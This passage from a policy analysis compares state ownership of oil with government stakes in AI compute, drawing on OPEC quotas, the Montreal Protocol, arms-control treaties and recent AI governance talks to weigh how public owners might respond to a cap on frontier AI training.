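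Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues reach a very different result in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*. They estimate that OPEC's market power reduced carbon dioxide emissions by more than 67 billion tonnes between 1970 and 2021, because members sold less oil than they would have in a competitive market. The two studies partly measure different things. Colgan tests whether joining OPEC changes how much a country produces, which excludes any restraint that Saudi Arabia would have shown anyway. Asker and colleagues include that restraint because they compare members' production with what it would have been under competition. Both could be right if a few rich Gulf states do most of the holding back.

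More recent evidence is mixed. OPEC checks compliance against outside estimates, known as secondary sources, and cannot fine members. After Saudi Arabia publicly rebuked the Emirates for overproducing in 2021, OPEC dropped the International Energy Agency from those sources, according to Deccan Herald's *The cheating game inside the OPEC oil cartel*, an opinion column that describes this as a way to hide the problem. In May 2024 Russia exceeded its quota by 133,000 barrels a day on OPEC's figures and by more on its own, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Since then, OPEC+ has pressed members who overproduce to compensate with extra cuts later, and Hart Energy reports that the group's output in one June came within 0.2% of its target. The idle capacity in 2025 also suggests that some owners left oil unsold.

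The quotas currently restrain few Gulf members. The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most Gulf members are pumping well below their targets because of the war.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Industrialised countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Unlike an oil quota, the phase-out destroyed the value of existing plants.

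China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, saying they needed money and technology. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on checks that output had fallen. China's CFC producers included state-owned firms such as Juhua, which belongs to the Zhejiang provincial government.

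China's CFC output peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998. On 1 July 2007, two and a half years early, it shut five of its last six plants making CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. That left about 550 tonnes a year for asthma inhalers. The World Bank's *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants* (2007) says that the fund and the bank had supported 31 earlier closures, and that China could close the plants because it had developed alternatives.

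Some of those alternatives were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to the ozone layer but still damage it, so the fund had to pay again. In 2011 it agreed to spend $265 million on reducing China's use of HCFCs by 17%, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. In 2013 it promised up to $385 million more to end their production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. China had to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for the uses the treaty controls. Funded plants could not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty allows. By September 2014 China had closed five lines with a capacity of 88,000 tonnes, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). Those lines had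 produced only 58,864 tonnes, so about a third of their capacity was idle. Paying to close idle capacity stops the owner from restarting it, even if it looks wasteful.

The Chinese government estimated that the 2013 agreement would prevent the production of 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs, with the same warming effect as 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If that is right, the fund paid about $90 per tonne of HCFCs, or 5 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimate is not neutral, since China was being paid to cut production, but the price would be low even if the estimate were several times too high. Compensation was affordable because the industry was small. By 2009, oil producers were asking for at least $100 billion, about 260 times what the fund paid in total.

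Besides money, trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A developing country that wanted to export appliances would therefore lose customers by staying out. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this threat did a lot to make the treaty work, because it made joining more attractive as membership grew. Substitutes made the treaty easier for industry to accept. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which were only about 2% of its sales, and it expected to sell the replacements.

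Making one of the HCFCs that the treaty is phasing out releases a powerful greenhouse gas as waste, and a separate Kyoto scheme let factories sell carbon credits for destroying that gas. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, calculated in 2007 that some factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave their owners a reason to make more of it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Paying factories to reduce a by-product can thus strengthen the industry that a treaty is trying to close.

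In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen since about 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, and an environmental group found that makers of insulating foam were using CFC-11 illegally. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell. A factory is fairly easy to hide from inspectors, but monitoring stations in other countries can detect the gas it releases.

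### Missiles and inspectors

Governments own all of the world's nuclear weapons and have still agreed to limit them, so ownership alone does not prevent limits. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

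The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but in return the treaty removed American Pershing II missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in around ten minutes. The loss was tolerable because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons and could keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the military. A missile is worth much less to a nuclear power once its rival gives up the matching missile, but closing an oil field in one country doesn't reduce the value of another country's fields in the same way.

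Both sides had to let foreign inspectors into military sites. They exchanged lists of missiles and their locations, and inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and at first made up to 20 short-notice visits a year. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check what left the factories. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

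In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made its own accusations. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. Inspections might have caught the violation earlier, but those at Votkinsk probably wouldn't have, because a different manufacturer made the disputed missile. American officials also complained that the treaty didn't bind China, which had built up a large force of such missiles. By then each government had its own reason to want such missiles again.

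The treaties on long-range weapons lasted longer. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Arms control also involved compensation. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as power station fuel, earning around $17 billion over twenty years. Russia was short of money at the time and had far more uranium than it needed, conditions that a buyer can't count on.

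### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale while it was negotiating and observing nuclear limits. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of its three depositary governments. The Soviet Union nevertheless expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

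In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992.

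State ownership made the violation much easier to hide. The same government ran the laboratories, hospitals, newspapers and police, so nobody inside the country had both the evidence and the freedom to publish it. A private company can also cheat, as the Chinese foam makers did, but it usually can't seize medical records. Ownership doesn't fully explain the violation, though, since the Soviet state also owned the missiles it destroyed under the INF Treaty. The convention had no inspections, and a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs can't show what is growing in a plant's fermenters the way they can show a missile base.

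### Conditions for agreement

| Agreement | Gain from others' restraint | Payment to the owner | Substitute | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC+ cuts | Higher price | None | None needed | Outside estimates, no penalties |
| Montreal Protocol, for China | Modest | Yes | Yes | Audits and air measurements |
| INF Treaty | Rival's missiles removed | None | Other nuclear weapons | Inspectors on site |
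| Biological Weapons Convention | Rival's programme banned, if it complied | None | Nuclear weapons | None |

Public owners seem to accept limits either when they gain from joint restraint or when they are paid. OPEC members need no compensation because quotas raise the price of their oil, while China gained little when other countries closed plants making ozone-depleting chemicals, and received money instead. The payment is smaller when substitutes for the restricted product are available. Verification matters most where a secret violation would bring a large advantage. OPEC tolerates considerable cheating because an extra 100,000 barrels a day hurts other members only slightly, but a hidden weapons programme could decide a war.

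Four agreements are too few to establish any of this firmly, and three of them were included because governments more or less kept to them for years. But the conditions help explain why Saudi Arabia can lead OPEC's cuts and still resist a climate treaty. Limits on oil demand bring exporters no joint gain, and nobody has offered compensation on the scale of the loss. Electric cars give drivers a substitute for oil but don't replace the income of those who own it. Only the verification condition would be fairly easy to meet, since oil sales are hard to hide for long.

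Owners can also stop accepting terms they once agreed to. As ADNOC added capacity, the Emirates gave up more revenue by keeping to its quota, and China's missiles made the INF Treaty less attractive to the United States. An owner that keeps building oil wells or data centres may accept a limit and find it intolerable a few years later. The Montreal Protocol has held up better, probably in part because the owners dismantled their plants and had other products to sell.

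## Which states hold stakes in AI compute and how they have negotiated

No government has yet had to accept or refuse a treaty that limits frontier AI, so nobody can check directly whether public owners of AI compute behave like public owners of oil. But many governments have invested in the industry, mostly in amounts that are small relative to their budgets, and since 2023 they have voted, signed declarations and held talks about AI. The United States has resisted international rules on AI more than any other country, and it began doing so before it bought its best-known stake.

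### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel, which makes processors for personal computers and servers, for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded but not yet handed over, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a critical Los Angeles Times column that says the government has since acquired stakes in dozens of public companies.

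The U.S. government's shares in Intel give it little control over the company. It has no seat on the board, and the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, must generally vote as the board recommends (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). The Saudi government, by contrast, decides how much oil the country may pump.

The stake is also smaller than the headline figure. All 433.3 million shares in the agreement were worth $28.5 billion at the 30 October 2026 closing price of $65.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). But Intel initially issued only about 275 million of them. It releases the rest as the government pays for a separate programme of secure chips, and released about 24 million in the first nine months of 2026. The government therefore held roughly 300 million shares,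 worth about $20 billion, plus any that Intel released in late 2025.

Intel depends less on frontier AI than one might infer from its share price. Its data centre and AI business brought in $7.3 billion of its $16.5 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but most of those sales are server processors rather than the chips developers use to train large models. A cap on training compute would therefore hurt Intel far less than Nvidia. Intel's shares fell 28.6% on 30 October mainly because the company expected weak sales of personal computers.

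The US government owns no Nvidia shares, but it has claimed a percentage of some of the company's sales. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* describes fees equal to 15% of certain chip sales to China and 25% of sales of more advanced chips there. Nvidia's lawyers say the company merely confirmed that it would follow federal regulations. The fees resemble an oil royalty more closely than the government's Intel shares do, because Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024. President Trump has also suggested buying part of Nvidia, but no talks had taken place by early December 2026, according to finanzen.at's *President Trump Wants the Government to Buy Nvidia Stock* (2026).

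### Oil exporters that also own AI compute

Saudi Arabia launched its AI company, Humain, in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud computing and develop an Arabic language model. On 1 November 2026 the Public Investment Fund (PIF) and Aramco announced that Aramco had bought 49% of Humain for 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash plus some of its own AI and computing assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. The PIF keeps 51%. The same state shareholders would lose money under a strong climate treaty and might also lose money under a strong AI treaty.

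Humain's targets are much larger than its contracts. It plans 3 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain's expanded collaboration with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts (MW), or about 27,000 chips. Humain has set aside 50 MW of that for an unnamed American client. The cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to take half of the 100 MW under construction at Humain's campus in Neom, on the Red Sea. Humain buys from other suppliers too, but it seems unlikely to reach the 1.7 GW it wants in 2027.

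One of Humain's building contracts gives a rough idea of what the full plan would cost. It is worth 8.8 billion riyals for a 250-megawatt data centre, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). If that price is typical and doesn't include the chips, the buildings for 3 GW would cost:

8.8 billion × (3,000 ÷ 250) ≈ 106 billion riyals

The chips usually cost two or three times as much as the building, so the total might be 320–420 billion riyals. That is about a third of one year's revenue for the Saudi government, spread over about four years, and Humain hopes lenders and outside investors will pay for much of it. Oil provides more than half of the government's revenue every year.

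Abu Dhabi has bought stakes in AI laboratories through MGX, which its state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States. MGX doesn't publish full accounts, but the press reported in 2024 that it might eventually manage more than $100 billion. G42 is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that it plans to expand to 5 GW, with OpenAI as a customer for the first gigawatt. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic.

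The Gulf states need American export licences to buy the best chips for their data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.

Norway also has stakes in both oil and AI compute. Its oil fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia, a holding probably worth more than Washington's Intel shares. The Nvidia shares are a small part of a portfolio of thousands of listed companies, though, and Norwegian officials could sell them within weeks, which they could not do with an oil field or a half-built data centre.

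### Public money for chip factories and supercomputers

China holds its stakes mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund". It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total, 687 billion yuan (about $95 billion), is less than half of what the state's cigarette monopoly brings in each year. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the latest round, and the big state banks also contributed. The fund has invested in SMIC, the country's largest chip maker, which manufactures AI chips for Huawei.

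Japan has concentrated its money on one company, Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony and six other firms set up in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. It planned to start mass production in 2027. The founders put in 7.3 billion yen, and by spring 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion, more than 200 times as much. That year parliament passed a law that lets the government buy shares as well as give subsidies. Rapidus has since attracted more private money, but it could hardly have existed without the state.

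The European Union (EU) invests more in computers than in companies. It shares the cost of supercomputers with its member states through a joint body called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC paid half of the roughly €500 million cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

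Owners of public computers could lose under a strict treaty even if they never meant to compete at the frontier. Each of JUPITER's chips can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers use for training. If the machine reached a third of its peak speed, it would perform:

24,000 × 10^15 ÷ 3 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

JUPITER would then take about 35 hours to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The limit would apply to each training run, and researchers mostly use JUPITER for smaller jobs and for work outside AI, so the machine would still be useful. But Europe could no longer use it to train a large model of its own, and politicians give such training as one of the reasons for building these machines.

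### How large the stakes are

| Government | Public stake | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco's cash payment for Humain, 9.9 billion riyals | 0.8% of one year's revenue |
| United States | All the Intel shares in the agreement, $28.5 billion | 0.5% of one year's federal revenue |
| China | Three rounds of the chip fund, 687 billion yuan | 3% of one year's general revenue |
| Japan | Support for Rapidus by 2025, 1.7 trillion yen | 2% of one year's tax revenue |
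| United Arab Emirates | MGX, if it reached $100 billion | Nearly a fifth of one year's GDP |

At the rate of the first half of 2026, the Saudi government takes in 9.9 billion riyals from oil in less than six days. Even this comparison overstates the relative size of the AI stakes, because most are one-off sums that governments have spent or shares they hold, while oil income arrives every year. No finance ministry would have to cut spending next year if a treaty made any one of the stakes in the table worthless.

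The Emirates may be an exception because their stake could become large compared with their economy, although the figure is an ambition reported in the press, not money MGX has invested. The table also leaves out the taxes governments collect from private AI companies and their shareholders, which for the United States are probably worth much more than the Intel shares.

### Who holds the stake and who negotiates

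The energy ministry that oversees the Saudi oil industry also leads the Saudi delegation to the climate talks. The closest equivalents in AI are also in the Gulf. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the PIF and Humain. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs MGX and G42. Both governments therefore know what a limit on compute would cost them without hearing it from lobbyists.

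The United States separates these jobs more, but not completely. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, issues the export rules for chips and houses the federal centre that tests frontier models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been the main public voice on the AI talks with China. There is no sign that Commerce officials have softened a safety position to protect Intel's share price. But if the government bought part of Nvidia, the department might have to decide on rules that directly affect the value of its own shares.

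### The vote on the UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the IPCC in some ways, but its 40 members serve as individuals, and governments don't approve its reports line by line. A delegation that objects to a finding therefore can't contest the wording during approval, which is the method that has worked best for Saudi Arabia in climate science.

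In February 2026 the American representative demanded a recorded vote on the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. Europe, Russia and China all voted in favour, according to Inquirer. The American objection did not delay the panel in the General Assembly, though at a COP it might have done so for years.

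The American representative gave sovereignty as one reason, called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" by the UN, and said the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. She didn't mention public investments. The panel only writes reports and can't regulate anything. Paraguay is not known to hold a significant stake in AI compute. The most likely reason for its vote seems to be that its government is close to the Trump administration.

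Ukraine's delegate is the only one on record as raising a conflict of interest. He objected to the expert Russia had nominated because of the expert's links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have objected anyway. But the complaint will come up again, since few countries with a large public stake in AI have many experts who are entirely independent of that stake.

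### The Emirati position in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Emirati minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, asked other governments to govern AI's "impact and outcomes" instead of regulating the technology itself, and to focus less on individual models, according to *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency, WAM.

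Al Olama distinguishes a technology from its harms, much as OPEC distinguishes fossil fuels from their emissions. An agreement based on his distinction could ban AI-assisted fraud, for example, but could not easily cap training compute, because a cap restricts a technology before anyone knows what harm it will do.

One speech doesn't show that Emirati delegates would obstruct a compute cap. Plenty of people with no stake in compute also think governments should regulate how people use AI and leave the models alone. Al Olama didn't block anything, and he told the UN secretary-general that the Emirates supported a global framework. The speech is still a reason to look closely at Emirati delegates if governments ever negotiate a cap.

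Companies were also present in Geneva. After the dialogue, the UN announced a separate commission on spreading the benefits of AI, whose members include executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company with state shareholders. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that civil-society groups and academics complained that they had no seats. The UN's AI process has no equivalent of the tobacco convention's rule against industry influence.

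### Summit declarations

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Japan, signed a declaration there that said the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required only that they continue talks.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and Japan, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and more than 80 other governments signed the New Delhi declaration in February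 2026, but the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion column in Arab News, interprets the American stance as accepting voluntary coordination.

The declarations have committed governments to less since Bletchley, so a signature is now a weaker sign of a government's position. In September 2026, the G20's innovation ministers reached a consensus statement, which the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes as covering pro-innovation policy and worker training. China and the United States could both support that without giving up anything.

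### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Most advanced chips and AI computing capacity are in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), so a compute limit would depend most on those two countries. Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced that the talks would continue as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the two countries would set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese version says "AI". In both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise to "exchange views" but don't mention limits.

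The next day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee for safety, but the accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Intel, the chip maker in which the government holds shares, did not sign, so the accord doesn't apply to it.

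Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, which both governments put in writing.

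The channel is still mostly an idea. Experts told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He pointed out that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Regardless of who owns the chips, a freeze would therefore look like a defeat to Beijing, and Washington would worry that China would use a slowdown to close the gap.

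### Explaining the American refusal

Public investment poorly explains the American position, which changed before the government took its stake in Intel. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. In February his government refused to sign the Paris statement, and in August it took the Intel stake. The Biden administration had awarded Intel the grants that later paid for the shares, and it had supported the Bletchley declaration. The two administrations therefore took opposite positions with much the same public money committed to Intel, and the change came with an election, as it has in American climate policy.

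More evidence points to rivalry with China. The American representative cited strategic competition in the UN vote, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restriction is likely to cost American cloud companies some business, so the administration is evidently willing to limit AI compute at a financial cost when the limit applies to China.

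The Trump administration would probably have disliked the panel for ideological reasons even if China had no chip industry. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and his government has left or attacked UN bodies that have nothing to do with AI.

The influence of private lobbying is harder to assess. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The money surely helps to keep domestic regulation weak. But the companies disagree with one another, and some of their leaders have asked for tighter rules. The September summit followed weeks of such calls, and Trump still refused. These divisions make it hard to explain his refusal as simply doing what the industry wanted.

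The strongest evidence for a money motive comes from chip exports. The US government has licensed sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and wants a quarter of the proceeds. It gained income by relaxing a limit that rivalry with China would have favoured. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, and the fee may have been a way to make the decision look better rather than the reason for it. The fee could also tie a future government to the trade, because an official who proposes to stop the sales will have to explain the lost revenue, as Saudi officials do with oil.

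### Invested governments that backed rules

The EU has gone furthest in regulating an industry that it also finances. Its AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't ban training above that threshold, which is ten times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. After companies and several governments complained about the burden, the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but not the duties for the largest models. Few of the companies that build those models are European, so the duties fall mostly on foreign firms. The EU may find these duties harder to defend if the gigafactories produce a European competitor.

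Japan was already funding Rapidus in 2023, when it led the G7, a group of large rich democracies, in writing a code of conduct for AI developers. The code asks companies to test their models and reduce the risks, but it is voluntary.

In Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Two of them, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (a government research centre), were from Abu Dhabi. This promise is unusual for a publicly owned developer because it covers development as well as use. However, the institute's models were well behind the best American ones, so it was unlikely to reach the point where it had promised to stop any time soon.

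China is the hardest case to judge. Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to work with him to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. China voted for the UN panel and signed the Bletchley and Paris texts. In July 2026 it got 28 other countries to join it in agreeing to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. But its representative asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which in practice means more AI in more countries. China also opposes the American chip controls, the main international limit on compute in force. The principles it has supported would require little of it, and it has not publicly offered to limit its own training runs.

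## Where the comparison between oil and AI compute holds and where it fails

Public money in AI is still small next to government budgets, so comparing it with state oil is partly a guess about what would happen if it grew. But some differences don't depend on size, most obviously how long the asset keeps its value.

### How long a stake lasts

Suppose a government buys $50 billion of AI chips and writes them off evenly over five years, which means it records a fifth of the cost as an expense each year. Talks on a treaty then last four years, about as long as governments have negotiated over plastics without agreeing on a text. The remaining value is:

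$50 billion − 4 × $10 billion = $10 billion

An oil exporter with 60 years of reserves, pumping at a constant rate, uses up just under 7% of its oil in the same four years. The value of its future sales falls by only about 1%, assuming a constant oil price and 5% interest, because it still has 56 years of sales ahead and income 60 years away was worth very little to begin with. After four years of talks, the exporter has almost as much reason to delay as it had at the start, while the chip owner has used up most of what it wanted to protect. If the treaty exempted existing chips for five years, the owner would lose nothing on the fleet.

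Large technology companies write off AI chips over five or six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, but some investors think the chips lose value faster. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, puts their economic life at two to three years. According to the National Law Review, he estimates that the longer schedules could inflate the big cloud companies' profits by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports a similar view from Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates. By Brightman's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost $4,400 in its fourth. If he is right, the $50 billion fleet would be worth nothing before the talks ended.

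Rental prices in 2026 suggest that older AI chips are holding their value. Rents for the H100 rose 35% between January and the autumn, and the six-year-old A100 also cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the chips lasting. But Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), an analysis written for investors, also finds the hyperscalers' depreciation estimates reasonable. Older chips stay useful partly because many customers run open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cost much less to run than closed models of similar ability, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*.

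High rents during a shortage don't show what the chips would earn under a treaty that reduced demand for them. Even if chips lasted ten years, the fleet would lose 40% of its value during the talks. Buildings last longer, and ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft recently raised the expected life of its offices and data centres from 15 to 25 years. But a building with a power supply has uses other than training frontier models.

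### Governments that keep buying

A government that wants to stay in AI doesn't buy one fleet and stop. Brightman told Tully that only about a third of the big cloud companies' spending adds capacity and the rest replaces old equipment. Suppose the government buys $10 billion of chips every year instead of $50 billion at once. Just after each purchase, its chips are worth:

10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = $30 billion

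The total is the same every year, so after four years of talks this government has as much to lose as it did at the start. Waiting for the chips to lose their value doesn't help the other side.

This is a strong objection, but the government can also stop buying chips. If the parties give it two years' notice and it buys none in that time, its chips are worth $12 billion when the limit takes effect, and after five years they are worth nothing. An oil exporter that stops drilling still owns the reserve. Colgan and colleagues expect the hardest resistance from owners who can't leave their business without a major loss, but a chip owner can leave in a few years.

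However, the government has to believe the notice. If it expects the treaty to fail, it will keep buying compute, and if it expects the treaty to succeed, it may buy and train faster to get ahead of the limit. A fund that spends $10 billion a year on data centres also acquires suppliers, lenders and officials who want the spending to continue. Officials like these have kept the Saudi delegation's position steady for thirty years, and they could do the same for AI even without a long-lived asset.

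### Limits that leave the chips running

A limit on frontier AI doesn't necessarily reduce what chips earn. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would keep their chips and go on running existing models on them in monitored facilities, so owners would perhaps lose rather little. Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter version in which the parties would scrap existing chips and the factories that make them, and owners would lose their whole fleets. A government that broke the stricter agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to react. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because it has a better chance politically.

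How much a public owner of compute would lose under a training cap depends on chip rents. Companies that train frontier models use a large share of the best chips, and if they stopped training, the chips' owners would have to find other customers. In Larsen and Dean's reallocation example, the share of a company's compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so customers would have to use about 2.7 times as much compute to keep those chips busy at the same price. Demand has sometimes grown that fast. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion about a quarter later.

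A limit on making new chips would have the opposite effect, much like a cap on oil supply. When demand outran supply in early 2026, H100 rents rose by 40%, according to SemiAnalysis. Renting out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour all year brings a government about $1.75 billion, and a 40% rise would add another $700 million. Governments that already own large fleets could therefore gain from a freeze on production, at least until their chips wore out, while those that have announced data centres but not yet filled them would lose. Saudi Arabia would probably lose, because the plans of its AI company, Humain, are far larger than its contracts.

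Owners that obstruct a training cap for several years could also end up with a worse limit. If someone has by then trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when people merely run it, Scher and colleagues say, governments would have to control running models as well as training them. Chips would then lose their main remaining use and become worthless.

A cap fixed in FLOP weakens every year because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three. A model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years and fit under the cap. That makes the cap easier for an owner to accept. It also explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to ask of a government with its own laboratory.

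### What governments hope to gain from AI

The chips may be the least of what a government thinks it would give up. Suppose it runs an economy of $1 trillion a year, roughly the size of Saudi Arabia's, and believes that unrestricted AI would add one percentage point to growth. Ignoring compounding, the economy would be $10 billion larger in the first year, $20 billion in the second, and so on. A limit that removed the extra growth for five years would cost:

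10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = $150 billion

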